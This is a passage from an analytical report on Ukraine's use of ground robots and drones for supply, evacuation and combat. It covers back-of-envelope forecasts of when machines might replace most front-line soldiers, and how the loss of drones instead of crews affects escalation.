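|---|---|---|
| 3rd Assault Brigade | 80% | Modern War Institute |
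| 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment | up to 90% | Bidochko |
| Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad | 90% | Modern War Institute |
| Positions around Pokrovsk, November 2025 | up to 90% | BBC, cited by Atlantic Council |

The two Pokrovsk figures may come from the same source. All four figures probably describe only the last leg, since trucks still bring supplies to distribution points in the rear. Flying drones also work on that leg, and Bidochko writes that heavy ones deliver almost all the food, ammunition and water to some of the most forward positions.

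About 19 of every 20 ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are supply or evacuation, according to Bidochko. The figure doesn't measure what share of the brigade's supplies robots carry, so soldiers could still be carrying most of them.

The rest of the army is far behind these leading units. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. Rivero says its robots carry up to 450 pounds (about 200 kg), so delivering 300 tons would take at least 1,500 missions, a fifth of the national total for January 2026. That month, 117 units had robots and ran an average of 64 missions each, enough to carry about 13 tons at 200 kg per mission. The brigade's robot commander told Kyiv Post that ten tons a week was typical, which would make the gap much smaller but still put the brigade at more than three times the average.

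### Evacuating the wounded

The 3rd Assault Brigade also reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers. In other units, robots may be replacing vehicles the army lacks. *Robots won’t replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both* (Mukhina, 2026) reports an 80 percent shortage of armoured vehicles for medical evacuation. The company sells both robots and armoured vehicles, so it has a commercial reason to call them complementary, but the two cases below suggest that it is right.

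The Bizon robot that rescued a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk in March 2026 spared a stretcher team a trip of about 12 km each way. It survived an FPV hit and took 12 hours for the round trip, averaging 2 km/h, although Ukrainian ground robots can often reach 15 km/h. The soldier waited hours for the robot and then spent hours aboard it, presumably without a medic. An armoured ambulance would have been much better for him if one could have survived the route.

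In the other case, described by Bidochko, a soldier was trapped for 33 days, and Ukrainian units lost six robots before a seventh rescued him. Rivero describes what is almost certainly the same rescue, and says the seventh robot was a Maul from the 1st Medical Battalion that returned under repeated drone strikes and survived at least one mine blast. The soldier lay in an armoured capsule designed to stop fragments.

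The two accounts disagree about the distance. Rivero says the soldier was 64 km inside Russian-held territory, while Bidochko describes a 64 km mission. Bidochko's version is far more likely, because Rivero's would mean a round trip of at least 128 km.

At the earlier quoted price of $5,500 to $30,000 each for Ukrainian robots, the six lost machines cost between $33,000 and $180,000. That is little money for saving a life, especially since rescue teams sent over the same ground might well have died. But the soldier had to survive for more than a month before a robot reached him, and many wounded people would not live that long.

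### The 30 percent estimate

Using fewer people on supply and evacuation routes should reduce casualties. The figure usually cited is a reduction of up to 30 percent. Rivero presents it as an observed result, while Bidochko describes it as an estimate from a 2024 General Staff model. Bidochko's account fits the dates better, because the Ukrainian government financed its first robot purchases in November 2024 and units received only about 2,000 robots that year, so the General Staff had little systematic use to measure.

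A simple calculation shows what 30 percent would require. Let x be the share of supply and evacuation trips that robots take over, y the share of a unit's casualties that used to happen on those trips, and e the share of human exposure that a robot removes from each trip. Then

reduction in casualties = x · y · e

For the 3rd Assault Brigade, x might be 0.8, and the worked example in the previous section gave an e of 0.95. A 30 percent reduction would then require a y of about 0.4, meaning that two in five casualties happened on these trips. That is plausible given how systematically Russian drones target supply teams, but Ukraine does not publish casualties by activity. With the same e and y, a unit whose robots make only a fifth of the trips would see a reduction of about 8 percent.

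Total casualties could also fall by less than this if commanders give more dangerous work to soldiers who no longer have to carry supplies. Rivero expects lower losses to leave more infantry for offensive operations.

The 30 percent figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate for units that use robots heavily. Testing it properly would require comparing similar units on similar stretches of front before and after they received robots. This is difficult because the best-led brigades tend to get the most equipment.

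### Laying and clearing mines

In the attacks that Watling studied, bomber drones did much of the minelaying. They dropped anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, along with spikes to puncture tyres, on the routes into a Russian-held sector, and FPV drones then attacked anyone who tried to get through. The aim was to make the Russians lose at least as much on each resupply trip as they delivered. After a successful attack, the same mines helped protect the captured ground.

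Ground robots also lay and clear mines, but only occasionally. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, supply and evacuation make up about 95 percent of ground-robot tasks, combat another 2 percent, and mine work and everything else the remaining 3 percent or so.

According to Rivero, the demining version of the ZMIY costs roughly $20,000, clears 7,000 square metres a day and can keep up with infantry at 4 km/h. If it clears a lane two metres wide, a day's clearance is a lane 3.5 km long, which it could drive in under an hour. It therefore probably clears mines much more slowly than it drives, in which case infantry following it would have to wait in the open.

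### Assaulting and holding ground

Some ground robots drive explosives into a bunker or trench and blow up. Others carry a machine gun or grenade launcher. The units Watling studied place armed robots to one side of the attack route so the robots can keep firing as the infantry closes in.

Biletskyi's corps has a specialist robot unit called NC13. The unit's deputy commander told Reuters that a robot had pulled a trailer carrying three bombs onto a bridge the Russians used for supply, and that the unit then blew up the bridge. In another operation, a robot with a machine gun suppressed a Russian assault while kamikaze drones attacked it from above. At least two Russian soldiers have surrendered to the unit's robots, according to The Jerusalem Post.

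Assaults by armed robots are still rare. UNITED24 Media, a state-run outlet with an incentive to publicise them, wrote in September that Ukraine had carried out "dozens". By then, Ukraine's robots had completed more than 111,000 supply and evacuation missions in 2026.

The attack by 28 robots near Lyman was unusually large. Russian Telegram channels said two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried a pair of AT-4 anti-tank weapons each, and eight carried explosives, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. An AT-4 fires only once, so if the report is accurate, 18 of the robots had two shots each and no soldier beside them to replace the spent weapons. The channels also said Russian forces had repelled the attack, but nobody has independently confirmed its size or outcome.

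Robots worked alongside infantry in Operation Vivaldi, the Third Army Corps' offensive in the north of the Donetsk region. The robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in on armoured trucks and hold the ground (Axe, 2026, *Armored assaults aren't dead*). The corps advanced a kilometre at a time under drone and air cover. In five months it reversed 18 months of Russian advances toward Sloviansk, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine’s 3rd Army Corps took the lessons of the failed 2023 counteroffensive*.

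Lieutenant Colonel Maksym Zhorin, a deputy commander of Ukraine's "Centre" grouping, concluded from Vivaldi that a robot cannot fully replace a fighter but can take over certain functions, and that the army still has many such functions left to hand over, Ukrinform reports.

In the best-known case of a robot holding ground alone, the Third Army Corps kept a machine-gun robot in a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025, maintaining and reloading it every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council.

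Rivero writes that the robot shielded Ukrainian infantry from repeated attacks, so there were presumably soldiers in positions behind it. The robot took over the most exposed post, but it did less than a garrison does. A machine gun can keep attackers off the ground in front of it, but it cannot search a cellar or dig a new position after shells destroy the old one.

### Can drones stand in for infantry?

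*‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that machines and the small crews that control them increasingly hold Ukraine's front. Front-line units often have 50 to 60 percent of their authorised troops, and some have only 30 percent. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 km of front, or one for every 400 to 800 metres. Drones, ground robots, sensors, mines and artillery cover the gaps. Twelve people could not hold such a line with rifles, so the machines are doing some of the infantry's work.

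Watling accepts that Ukraine's drones have been effective, but argues that the army has relied on them to make up for weak recruitment. This has left its defences thin enough for Russian soldiers to walk through. They usually go in groups of two to five, holding thermal sheeting away from their bodies to hide from heat-sensing cameras, while a command post follows them by drone and directs them by radio. Once near Ukrainian positions, they disrupt supplies. Ukrainian crews then have to search the area in front of their own lines, which helps Russian forces find and attack the crews. When bad weather grounds many of the drones, larger groups follow on motorbikes and buggies.

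A drone can kill a soldier crossing a field much more easily than one who has reached a building. The Atlantic Council makes the same point about infiltrators in towns, where soldiers have to clear and hold the ground. It also cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who says robots already reduce casualties but cannot yet replace people at scale.

The first results of Operation Vivaldi support Watling's argument. In September the Third Army Corps said it had cleared 75 square kilometres of Russian infiltrators and retaken another 10 from Russian occupation, according to vlasti.net's *Операція «Вівальді»* (2026). Russian soldiers had therefore infiltrated nearly nine-tenths of that area despite Ukraine's drones. The corps credited its success to mechanised brigades, assault troops, scouts and special forces, as well as to drone units that cut Russian supply routes.

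Supporters of drones can reply that a thin line does not need to stop every infiltrator if Russia's losses in attacking it are too high. In February 2026 Fedorov said Russia was losing 156 soldiers for each square kilometre in the Donetsk region, and that more than 200 would make further advances impossible. By that measure, Russian losses were heavy but not yet high enough to stop the advances.

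Fedorov said in January that about 200,000 Ukrainian soldiers were absent without leave and around two million men were evading mobilisation. Livingstone reports that analysts put the army's overall shortfall at 300,000. Drones did not create the infantry shortage, but they may have made it easier for Ukraine to put off fixing recruitment. That effect is harder to show than the infiltration itself.

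Ground robots replace only a small part of the missing labour. If each of October's 1,013 daily missions saved five trips on foot, as in Witcher's unit, robots replaced about 5,000 trips a day. If a soldier could make one trip every other day, this is the carrying work of about 10,000 soldiers, or 3 percent of the shortfall, before subtracting the robots' own crews. The robots probably help more by saving lives than by replacing soldiers, because those trips are among the most dangerous work at the front.

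The successful units that Watling studied use drones to make infantry attacks survivable. Their officers estimate losses of about 5 percent for successful attacks in good terrain and 10 percent in bad terrain, compared with up to 50 percent for unsuccessful attacks that do not use these methods. This comparison overstates the benefit of these methods because it compares successes with failures, and the figures come from only two commanders. Even in these attacks, infantry cleared the Russian positions with grenades, and fresh infantry then dug in to hold the ground.

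## How soon could machines do most of the fighting?

Drones already do much of the striking in Ukraine, but soldiers still occupy the forward positions. Most forecasts concern those soldiers, so "most of the fighting" here means that robots have replaced more than half of the people who would otherwise occupy forward positions.

### The Ukrainian targets

Andrii Biletskyi, whose Third Army Corps is among the heaviest users of ground robots, set the best-known target. "We will replace a third of soldiers with robots," he said in a March 2026 interview, according to UNITED24 Media.

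Other accounts give different conditions and deadlines. Asia Times reports that robots could eventually achieve the same third. According to the Lowy Institute, Biletskyi said that units which actively adopt robots could need up to 30 percent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and up to 80 percent fewer at an unstated later date. Online.UA reports that his adviser, Vladyslav Sobolevskyi, presented the 30 percent as a plan for the corps' own infantry, but eWeek's *Ukraine Plans 25,000 Ground Robots as Battlefield Automation Accelerates* (2026) describes it as a push by Ukraine as a whole. Euromaidan Press cites a Reuters interview in which Biletskyi aimed for 30 percent "by 2027", which could mean the end of 2026 or a year after that.

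The corps does not seem to have published a count of infantry posts that robots have taken over, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is. Most of the visible progress is in transport. Sobolevskyi said 70 percent of the corps' drone fleet worked on supply and evacuation, according to Euromaidan Press. In November a battalion commander said robots handled about 80 percent of the corps' front-line logistics, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026).

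Reducing the number of infantry a corps "needs" is also easier than it sounds, because many front-line units are badly under strength. A corps with 40 percent of its posts empty could declare that it needs 30 percent fewer infantry without withdrawing any soldiers from the front. That would still be a real gain if robots did the missing soldiers' work.

Ukraine's leaders also want robots eventually to carry all front-line supplies, eWeek reports, but they have given no date. Robots already carry most of the Third Army Corps's front-line supplies, but much of the army is far behind. The last tenth of deliveries will probably be the hardest to hand over, because it includes those on routes where robots get stuck or never come back.

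The largest estimate is from Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics, who told CEPA that replacing most soldiers in front-line positions would take about 150,000 to 200,000 ground robots "annually under current wartime conditions". Most of these would replace losses, so the standing fleet would be much smaller. She sells robots, so she has a reason to give a high estimate. Even her lower figure is three times President Zelensky's target of 50,000 for 2026.

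### How many positions could 200,000 robots hold?

Trybushna has not published her calculation, but a rough version is possible. Suppose a robot in a forward position lasts L days on average. It needs v service trips a day, and each trip costs another robot with probability q. Every position then uses up 1/L robots a day directly and vq on the trips, so an army that receives D robots a day can hold

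P = D/(1/L + vq)

positions. The machine-gun robot that held a position for 45 days needed servicing every 48 hours, which makes v 0.5. If a typical robot lasts ten days and one service trip in ten costs a robot, each position uses up 0.15 robots a day, and 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year would hold about 2,700 to 3,700 positions. If robots typically lasted 45 days, the same supply would hold 5,700 to 7,600.

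Trybushna's estimate works out to roughly three to eight robots per kilometre of Ukraine's front, which is more than 1,000 km long. The thinnest sectors have only one or two soldiers per kilometre. The estimate is therefore about the right size if one robot can do the work of one soldier in a position, but at present a robot can do only the watching and shooting.

Buying the robots would be expensive but not impossible. CEPA reports that DevDroid charges about $50,000 for a robot with a Browning machine gun, compared with $30,000 for an unarmed one. At those prices, the robots would cost $6.5 billion to $8.7 billion a year if each lasted ten days, around half of what Ukraine's procurement agency is on course to spend on all drones.

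Servicing would be harder to arrange. The positions would need 1,400 to 3,800 service trips a day, more than all the supply and evacuation missions Ukraine's robots ran in October. Someone also has to change the battery and reload the gun at the end of each trip. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told Asia Times that reloading is one reason armed robots are an imperfect substitute for infantry.

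Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in July 2026, wants to give this job to humanoid robots. In September he launched a private initiative called Army of Robots. Its humanoids would begin with simple tasks such as reloading a machine gun, replacing a battery or installing a sensor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'*. Fedorov reportedly wants one to kill a Russian soldier within six months of the launch, by late March 2027. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots* that he aims for a price of $10,000 to $20,000 per robot and thinks Ukraine needs tens of thousands.

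A humanoid robot that could reliably reload a gun in a muddy trench would matter more than one filmed killing someone, because it would remove one reason to send people forward every other day.

### If growth continued

From January to August 2026, Ukraine's monthly supply and evacuation missions doubled about every four months, reaching 25,000. At that pace, they would double four more times by December 2027, to about 400,000 a month. If one robot were lost for every six missions, Ukraine would lose about 67,000 robots a month, while its 2026 target provides about 4,200 a month.

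Ukrinform's figures show slower growth from August to October, which implies a doubling time of a little over six months. The table extends three growth paths to December 2027 and applies the low and high ends of the earlier estimate of permanent losses.

| Growth path | Missions a month, December 2027 | Robots lost a month at one in six | Robots lost a month at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months from August | 400,000 | 67,000 | 28,000 |
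| August–October growth rate continues | 150,000 | 25,000 | 10,500 |
| 3,100 more missions each month | 75,000 | 12,500 | 5,300 |

A loss rate of one in six is probably too pessimistic, since at that rate Ukraine would have lost 5,200 robots on October's missions alone, more than the target supplies. But even the lowest figure in the table exceeds 4,200 a month, so Ukraine will have to build more robots or lose fewer on every path.

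Comparisons with earlier periods make the growth look faster than it was. eWeek compares 22,000 missions in three months of early 2026 with 2,000 in the previous six months, a figure from Ukraine's commander-in-chief. That would be a 22-fold jump in the monthly rate. Units earn points for the missions they log, so much of the jump probably came from better record-keeping.

Demand for supplies is also limited. At 260 kg each, 400,000 missions a month would deliver 104,000 tonnes, or about 3.5 tonnes a day for every kilometre of a 1,000 km front. If a soldier in a forward position uses 20 kg a day, that would supply about 170,000 people there, surely far more than Ukraine has. Missions could reach 400,000 a month only if robots also did a lot of other work, much of it more dangerous. A soldier in the 3rd Assault Brigade told Asia Times that when a robot rolls out to lay barbed wire, every Russian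 FPV drone nearby tries to hit it.

### Closing a sixteenfold gap

If one robot is lost for every six missions, 400,000 missions a month would require 800,000 robots a year, 16 times the target output. At $10,000 each, the price one brigade gave Euromaidan Press, they would cost $8 billion a year.

Reducing losses could achieve the same result. If output met the target, permanent losses would have to fall from one robot in every six missions to about one in every hundred. If a third of missions end in serious damage and crews now save half of those robots, reaching that rate through repair alone would require them to save 97 percent.

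A combination of smaller improvements is much more plausible, because their effects multiply. Ukraine would close the whole gap if it raised output fourfold, to 200,000 a year, halved the share of missions that end in serious damage, and its crews saved three-quarters of the damaged robots instead of half. Each change has some precedent, because output grew faster than that in 2025 and workshops already repair most of the robots that reach them.

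Losses may instead be rising. The brigade that gave the $10,000 price said its robot losses doubled between December and January and that it was struggling to pay for replacements. It was also using more robots, so losses per mission may have risen much less.

Pilots would also run short. If missions last five hours, 400,000 a month would require about 8,300 eight-hour shifts at the controls each day, compared with roughly 630 in October. An army could train that many pilots over several years, but having each pilot supervise several robots would be much easier.

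The evidence that ground robots can drive themselves has improved within the past month. In late November, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that a robot had covered almost 20 km with nobody steering, which left its crew free to watch for mines and drones. Katola (2026) reports in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that the manufacturer Tencore says its software drove robots on such a route, and that this was the first operation of its kind in the world. Three weeks earlier, the company had said only that a summer mission was "maybe" the first.

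The robot that travelled 20 km followed a route that troops had scanned in advance, and shelling can change a route overnight. Its crew also stayed on duty. But if software improved enough that each robot needed a crew's attention for only a fifth of its mission, the 8,300 shifts would fall to about 1,700.

### Machines that build machines

A much faster change is possible if AI transforms production. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, considers the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any mental work people do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such an AI could also run machinery, because people have done skilled jobs through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for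 itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Extra factories are of little use today without people to staff them. Once a country can build robots to do its workers' jobs, it can put most of its output into more factories and robots, and growth compounds. Binder estimates the speed of this growth from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The estimate uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which all the industries in such an economy can expand together. With American production methods of 2017 and no new technology, physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half of the output went to other uses, each doubling would take 20 months.

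Growth would be slower at first because few automated factories exist. In Binder's model, the economy's production takes several years to double, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. A country that built 20 million robots a year could match Trybushna's upper estimate with 1 percent of them, or 200,000.

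Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill consider still faster growth in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then self-reproducing automated industry takes over, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They also discuss a case for output that eventually doubles every week, and the limits that natural resources would set.

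The first of these phases may matter most to armies because it needs no robot workers. AI could redesign a ground robot around parts that a car factory already buys, plan the new production line and direct the existing staff. A large car plant can make more than 200,000 vehicles a year, and a ground robot is a much simpler machine. Ukraine's published robot figures imply faster growth than Binder's yearly doubling, even without such help. A small industry can grow very quickly by taking workers and materials from larger ones.

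AI would help most if it reduced losses and improved repair as well as production. A robot that could drive itself as well as a good pilot could would not be stranded when its video link failed. AI systems that do design work might counter a new Russian jammer in days instead of weeks. Repair robots could work in places too dangerous for mechanics, and humanoid robots could service the guns.

### Why faster factories might not be enough

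All of this depends on AI reaching a level that Binder, in August 2026, thought the systems of the time were not close to. He gives 2030 and 2050 as examples of when it might happen. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about the argument in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, but a possible change this large still deserves some weight in a forecast.

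The enemy is a more direct problem. In the attrition model given earlier, the loss rate rises with the number of enemy drones, y, so the number of missions an army can sustain each day is

M = D/(ky)

If both sides double their production every year and y rises as fast as D, M does not change. Each army loses twice as many machines as the year before while doing the same amount of work. Two sides with equally good AI could double production several times without either sending more supplies forward. If production doubles every year, a side with a two-year head start would have four times its opponent's production and would gain a great deal.

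Machines might still do a larger share of the fighting in the evenly matched case, because more drones also make it harder for people to survive. If soldiers can no longer walk to a position, robots do all the carrying there, even if they do it badly.

Russia is also improving in ways that do not depend on AGI. Bidochko warns that Russia's planned Rassvet satellite network could eventually let it control drones online throughout Ukraine. That could put workshops and launch sites far behind the front at greater risk.

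Binder has a good answer to the objection that some jobs will resist automation. If people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. The argument is weaker at the front, because if the one remaining task is clearing cellars, an army can assign more people to it, but they face the same danger as before.

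Materials and testing would slow fielding most in the first few years. Binder notes that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so expensive ore would hardly affect long-run growth. But an army that wants thermal cameras next year depends on the few plants that already make the detectors. AI can shorten design work, but people still have to test the robot in mud and under jamming. Ukraine can do this within days. A peacetime army has to simulate the enemy, and its simulation may be out of date.

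### Earlier forecasts

Peacetime forecasts about robot armies have a poor record. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, the US Congress set a goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles would be uncrewed by 2015, but the Army fell far short. Many of those machines were supposed to come from Future Combat Systems, a plan for a networked family of crewed vehicles, robots and drones, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. Bidochko writes that this programme and the later Robotic Combat Vehicle stalled over cost or survivability.

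*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) lists several newer targets. The US Army said in 2017 that it wanted fully automated convoys, able to cross difficult terrain, at some point between 2021 and 2030, so it has about four years left. The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but had reportedly received hundreds when that period ended in August 2025. China and Russia plan to begin major automation of their forces between 2028 and 2030, a target too vague to assess.

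Ukraine has done much better at meeting targets for quantity. The Atlantic Council reports that Ukraine's defence ministry said it exceeded all its ground-robot supply targets for 2025. Ukraine's contracts for the first half of 2026 also came fairly close to the 25,000 robots that Brave1 had predicted.

The difference arose partly because the American programmes were more ambitious. Ukraine set targets for simple machines that factories already made and units badly wanted. The American programmes needed new vehicles, software and tactics to work together, without a war to force decisions. Replacing infantry resembles the American task more than the Ukrainian one. Pavel Shurmei, whose Kalinoŭski Regiment experimented with machine-gun robots, told Asia Times that his unit now uses robots mainly for supply. Trybushna says combat robots are rare because armies have not yet worked out how to use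 them at scale, not because the robots have failed.

### Three settings

The dates below are judgements, informed by the arithmetic and the record of earlier forecasts. Machines have about a one-in-ten chance of replacing most soldiers in forward positions by the fast date, an even chance by the middle date, and about a nine-in-ten chance by the slow date. The first two rows assume that such a war is going on at the time. The last row covers when a peacetime army could be ready to fight this way from the first day.

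| Setting | Fast | Middle | Slow | What limits it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static front near the factories | 2028 | 2031–2033 | after 2045 | Losses and servicing at the front |
| Ground war across an ocean | 2030 | 2035–2037 | after 2050 | Transport and repair |
| Country at peace | 2031 | 2036–2039 | after 2050 | Procurement and testing |

On a static front, production probably isn't the main obstacle, since doubling the 2026 target each year would bring output to 200,000 robots in 2028. The fast case also requires robots that can reload other robots, software that can drive over unscanned ground, and a loss rate that falls despite Russia's efforts to raise it. In the middle case, these advances arrive a few years apart, and infantry still clear buildings and service guns in the meantime. In the slow case, every improvement meets a countermeasure, and robots are still used mostly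 for transport.

The early dates for a static front would look much more likely if monthly missions passed 150,000 by the end of 2027 and combat made up a tenth of them, compared with about 2 percent in the 3rd Assault Brigade now. The later dates would look more likely if monthly missions were still below 75,000 by then and soldiers still went forward to change batteries. The most useful single figure would be the number of robots lost per thousand missions, which Ukraine could publish without revealing the size of its fleet.

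A force fighting across an ocean has to keep a long supply line full. If it needs 50 new robots a day and each spends six weeks in ports and at sea, 2,100 are always on the way. If a ship carrying 1,000 of them sinks, the force loses 20 days of replacements. The fast case therefore requires local production or very good repair, and better factories at home would help less than they do in Ukraine. Expendable drones and missiles could do most of the striking in such a war much earlier, since nobody has to recover or repair them.

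Exercises would provide the best early evidence. If an army kept several hundred robots working for a month despite jamming, with no manufacturers' staff and only the spares it had brought, that would justify making the middle date several years earlier. Another demonstration on a prepared course would not be enough to justify that change.

A country at peace loses few robots, but its robots still go out of date. If it buys 10,000 a year and each design stays useful for two years, it never has more than 20,000 that are fit to fight. Ukraine's target rate of supply would deliver that many in less than five months. To be ready on the first day of a war, a country at peace needs factories that can expand production at once and officers who have practised with the machines, as well as a stockpile.

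The US Army is trying to change how it buys robots through an office called Mission Autonomy, which starts from a battlefield problem and develops requirements with industry. Bidochko reports that at the office's launch in Detroit, an attendee with years of experience in Army robotics asked whether this was just another reset. Orders for tens of thousands of robots, delivered on time and modified every few months, would be a good reason to think it is more than that.

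AI could shorten all three timelines, but the peacetime one most, because a rich country has the most civilian industry to convert. The first signs would probably appear in ordinary factories. If robot output doubled for several years in a row while the number of workers making robots stayed flat, and power generation began to grow at close to Binder's pace, it would make sense to plan for the earlier dates.

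## Do supply and repair limits make escalation more or less likely?

Escalation is a rise in the violence, geographic reach or stakes of a conflict. Uncrewed systems can affect it long before they do most of the fighting, because risking only a machine is a different decision for a government from risking a crew. Losing a drone matters little if a factory can replace it within a week, but a government whose fleet is shrinking may find a drone worth defending by force.

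### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether the presence of a crew explains the difference between Russia's responses.

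He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned it was an MC-12, a crewed plane that does similar work, and that all four people aboard had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

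All three teams with crewed aircraft recommended a military strike, while none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. The result is therefore probably not luck, even with so few teams.

The drone teams still wanted to respond. Their proposals included a diplomatic protest, a show of force near the border and fighter escorts for later drone flights. One team threatened to strike if it happened again.

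Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when its pilot had been rescued.

The wargame is less informative about scarce drones, because the players thought of the Predator as old and mostly disposable. A Predator cost just over $4 million, about a quarter of the price of an MC-12. One player joked that the enemy was helping the Air Force to retire it. A team that had lost one of its last ten surveillance drones might have taken the loss more seriously.

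### Downed drones outside the laboratory

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk worth about $130 million. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. The United States answered with a cyberattack, and President Trump said a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". But Trump also wrote at the time that he had called off airstrikes ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die.

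In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and its operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States protested, released video of the encounter and kept flying in the region.

These cases fit Lin-Greenberg's argument, but losing a crewed aircraft does not always lead to strikes. In 1969, North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane, killing 31 Americans. The United States sent a large force to the area but did not attack.

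The best counterexample came at the end of May 2026, when Iran shot down an American MQ-1 during a ceasefire. The drone was over international waters, according to the US military. American fighters then destroyed Iranian air defences, a drone control station and two attack drones. Iran fired ballistic missiles toward bases in Kuwait that house American troops, and US forces shot down two of the missiles (Gambrell, 2026, *U.S. bombs Iranian military sites and downs missiles*).

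| Incident | Aircraft lost | Military response |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey and Russia, October 2015 | Drone | None visible |
| Turkey and Russia, November 2015 | Crewed jet | Airstrikes in Syria |
| Iran and United States, June 2019 | Drone | Cyberattack |
| Russia and United States, March 2023 | Drone | None visible |
| Iran and United States, May 2026 | Drone | Airstrikes in Iran |

The shootdown of the MQ-1 was only part of the reason for the May strikes. CENTCOM's *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026) says the strikes responded to Iranian actions that "included" the shootdown, and that the two attack drones threatened ships. A few days later, the US military shot down four Iranian drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz and then struck coastal radar sites, according to the Associated Press's *US military says it shot down Iranian drones* (2026). The stated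 reason this time was the threat to shipping, which may also have mattered more than the MQ-1 in May.

Scarcity may also have contributed. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken when repeated losses damage a state's ability to operate, and to weaken sooner for states with small fleets. By late May the US Air Force had lost about 30 Reapers and was far below its stated minimum. Destroying air defences protects the remaining drones, so the strikes fit his prediction, although CENTCOM did not mention a shortage.

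Iran has since claimed many more. On 21 November it announced that it had shot down its 58th MQ-9, according to *Iran’s IRGC downs US drone over Hormuz* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. In August The Washington Post had reported 45 losses. Iran and the United States had exchanged strikes days before the announcement, in a conflict that Iran's foreign minister calls "no war, no peace". These other hostilities make it hard to say what the loss of any single drone changed.

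### More confrontations, but milder ones

If losing a drone matters less than losing a pilot, leaders may send drones where they would never send a pilot. Lin-Greenberg accepts this, calling it a "moral hazard effect" in a 2026 talk that Vercesi (2026) describes in *The Remote Revolution*. He set it beside an "escalation control effect", which makes each incident less likely to grow into a war.

The other side may also be quicker to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft. NATO countries usually try to bring down Russian drones that enter their territory. But when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them without trying to shoot them down (Dizikes 2025, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*).

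Simmons-Edler and colleagues take the argument further and warn that autonomous weapons will make war more frequent. An aggressor that loses few soldiers faces less opposition at home. Evenly matched powers may start small clashes more readily, and some of these will grow. A weaker country that cannot kill the invader's soldiers may turn to terrorism or assassination instead. Even if each war kills fewer people, enough additional wars could raise the total number of deaths.

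Both arguments can be right, because the expected number of escalations is

incidents × chance that each one escalates

Suppose two countries have ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft and 10 percent of them escalate, which is one escalation a year. If drones lower the chance to 2 percent, the countries could have up to 50 incidents a year without escalating more often. Lin-Greenberg's experiments suggest that the chance falls, but they do not show by how much in real crises, and nobody has a good estimate of how many extra incidents drones cause.

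A government with 20 large drones and no way to replace them can't sustain many confrontations, so it should start fewer. But each drone it loses is a twentieth of its fleet, which gives it more reason to retaliate. Cheap, plentiful drones should have the opposite effects, producing more incidents but less anger about each.

The warning about frequent war is most convincing for raids, patrols and long-range strikes, which machines can already carry out with nobody near the target. It is less convincing for invasions, because Ukraine's experience suggests that an army still needs infantry to clear buildings and hold ground, and technicians close enough to the front to be killed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that governments require a significant human presence on the battlefield. For now, high losses and constant servicing largely force any country that wants to occupy territory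 to have people there, but better repair and more capable robots would weaken this restraint.

### Attack early, settle or wait?

A country whose stocks are falling can estimate when they will run out. If it has S interceptors, fires u a day and receives r a day, they last

T = S/(u − r) days

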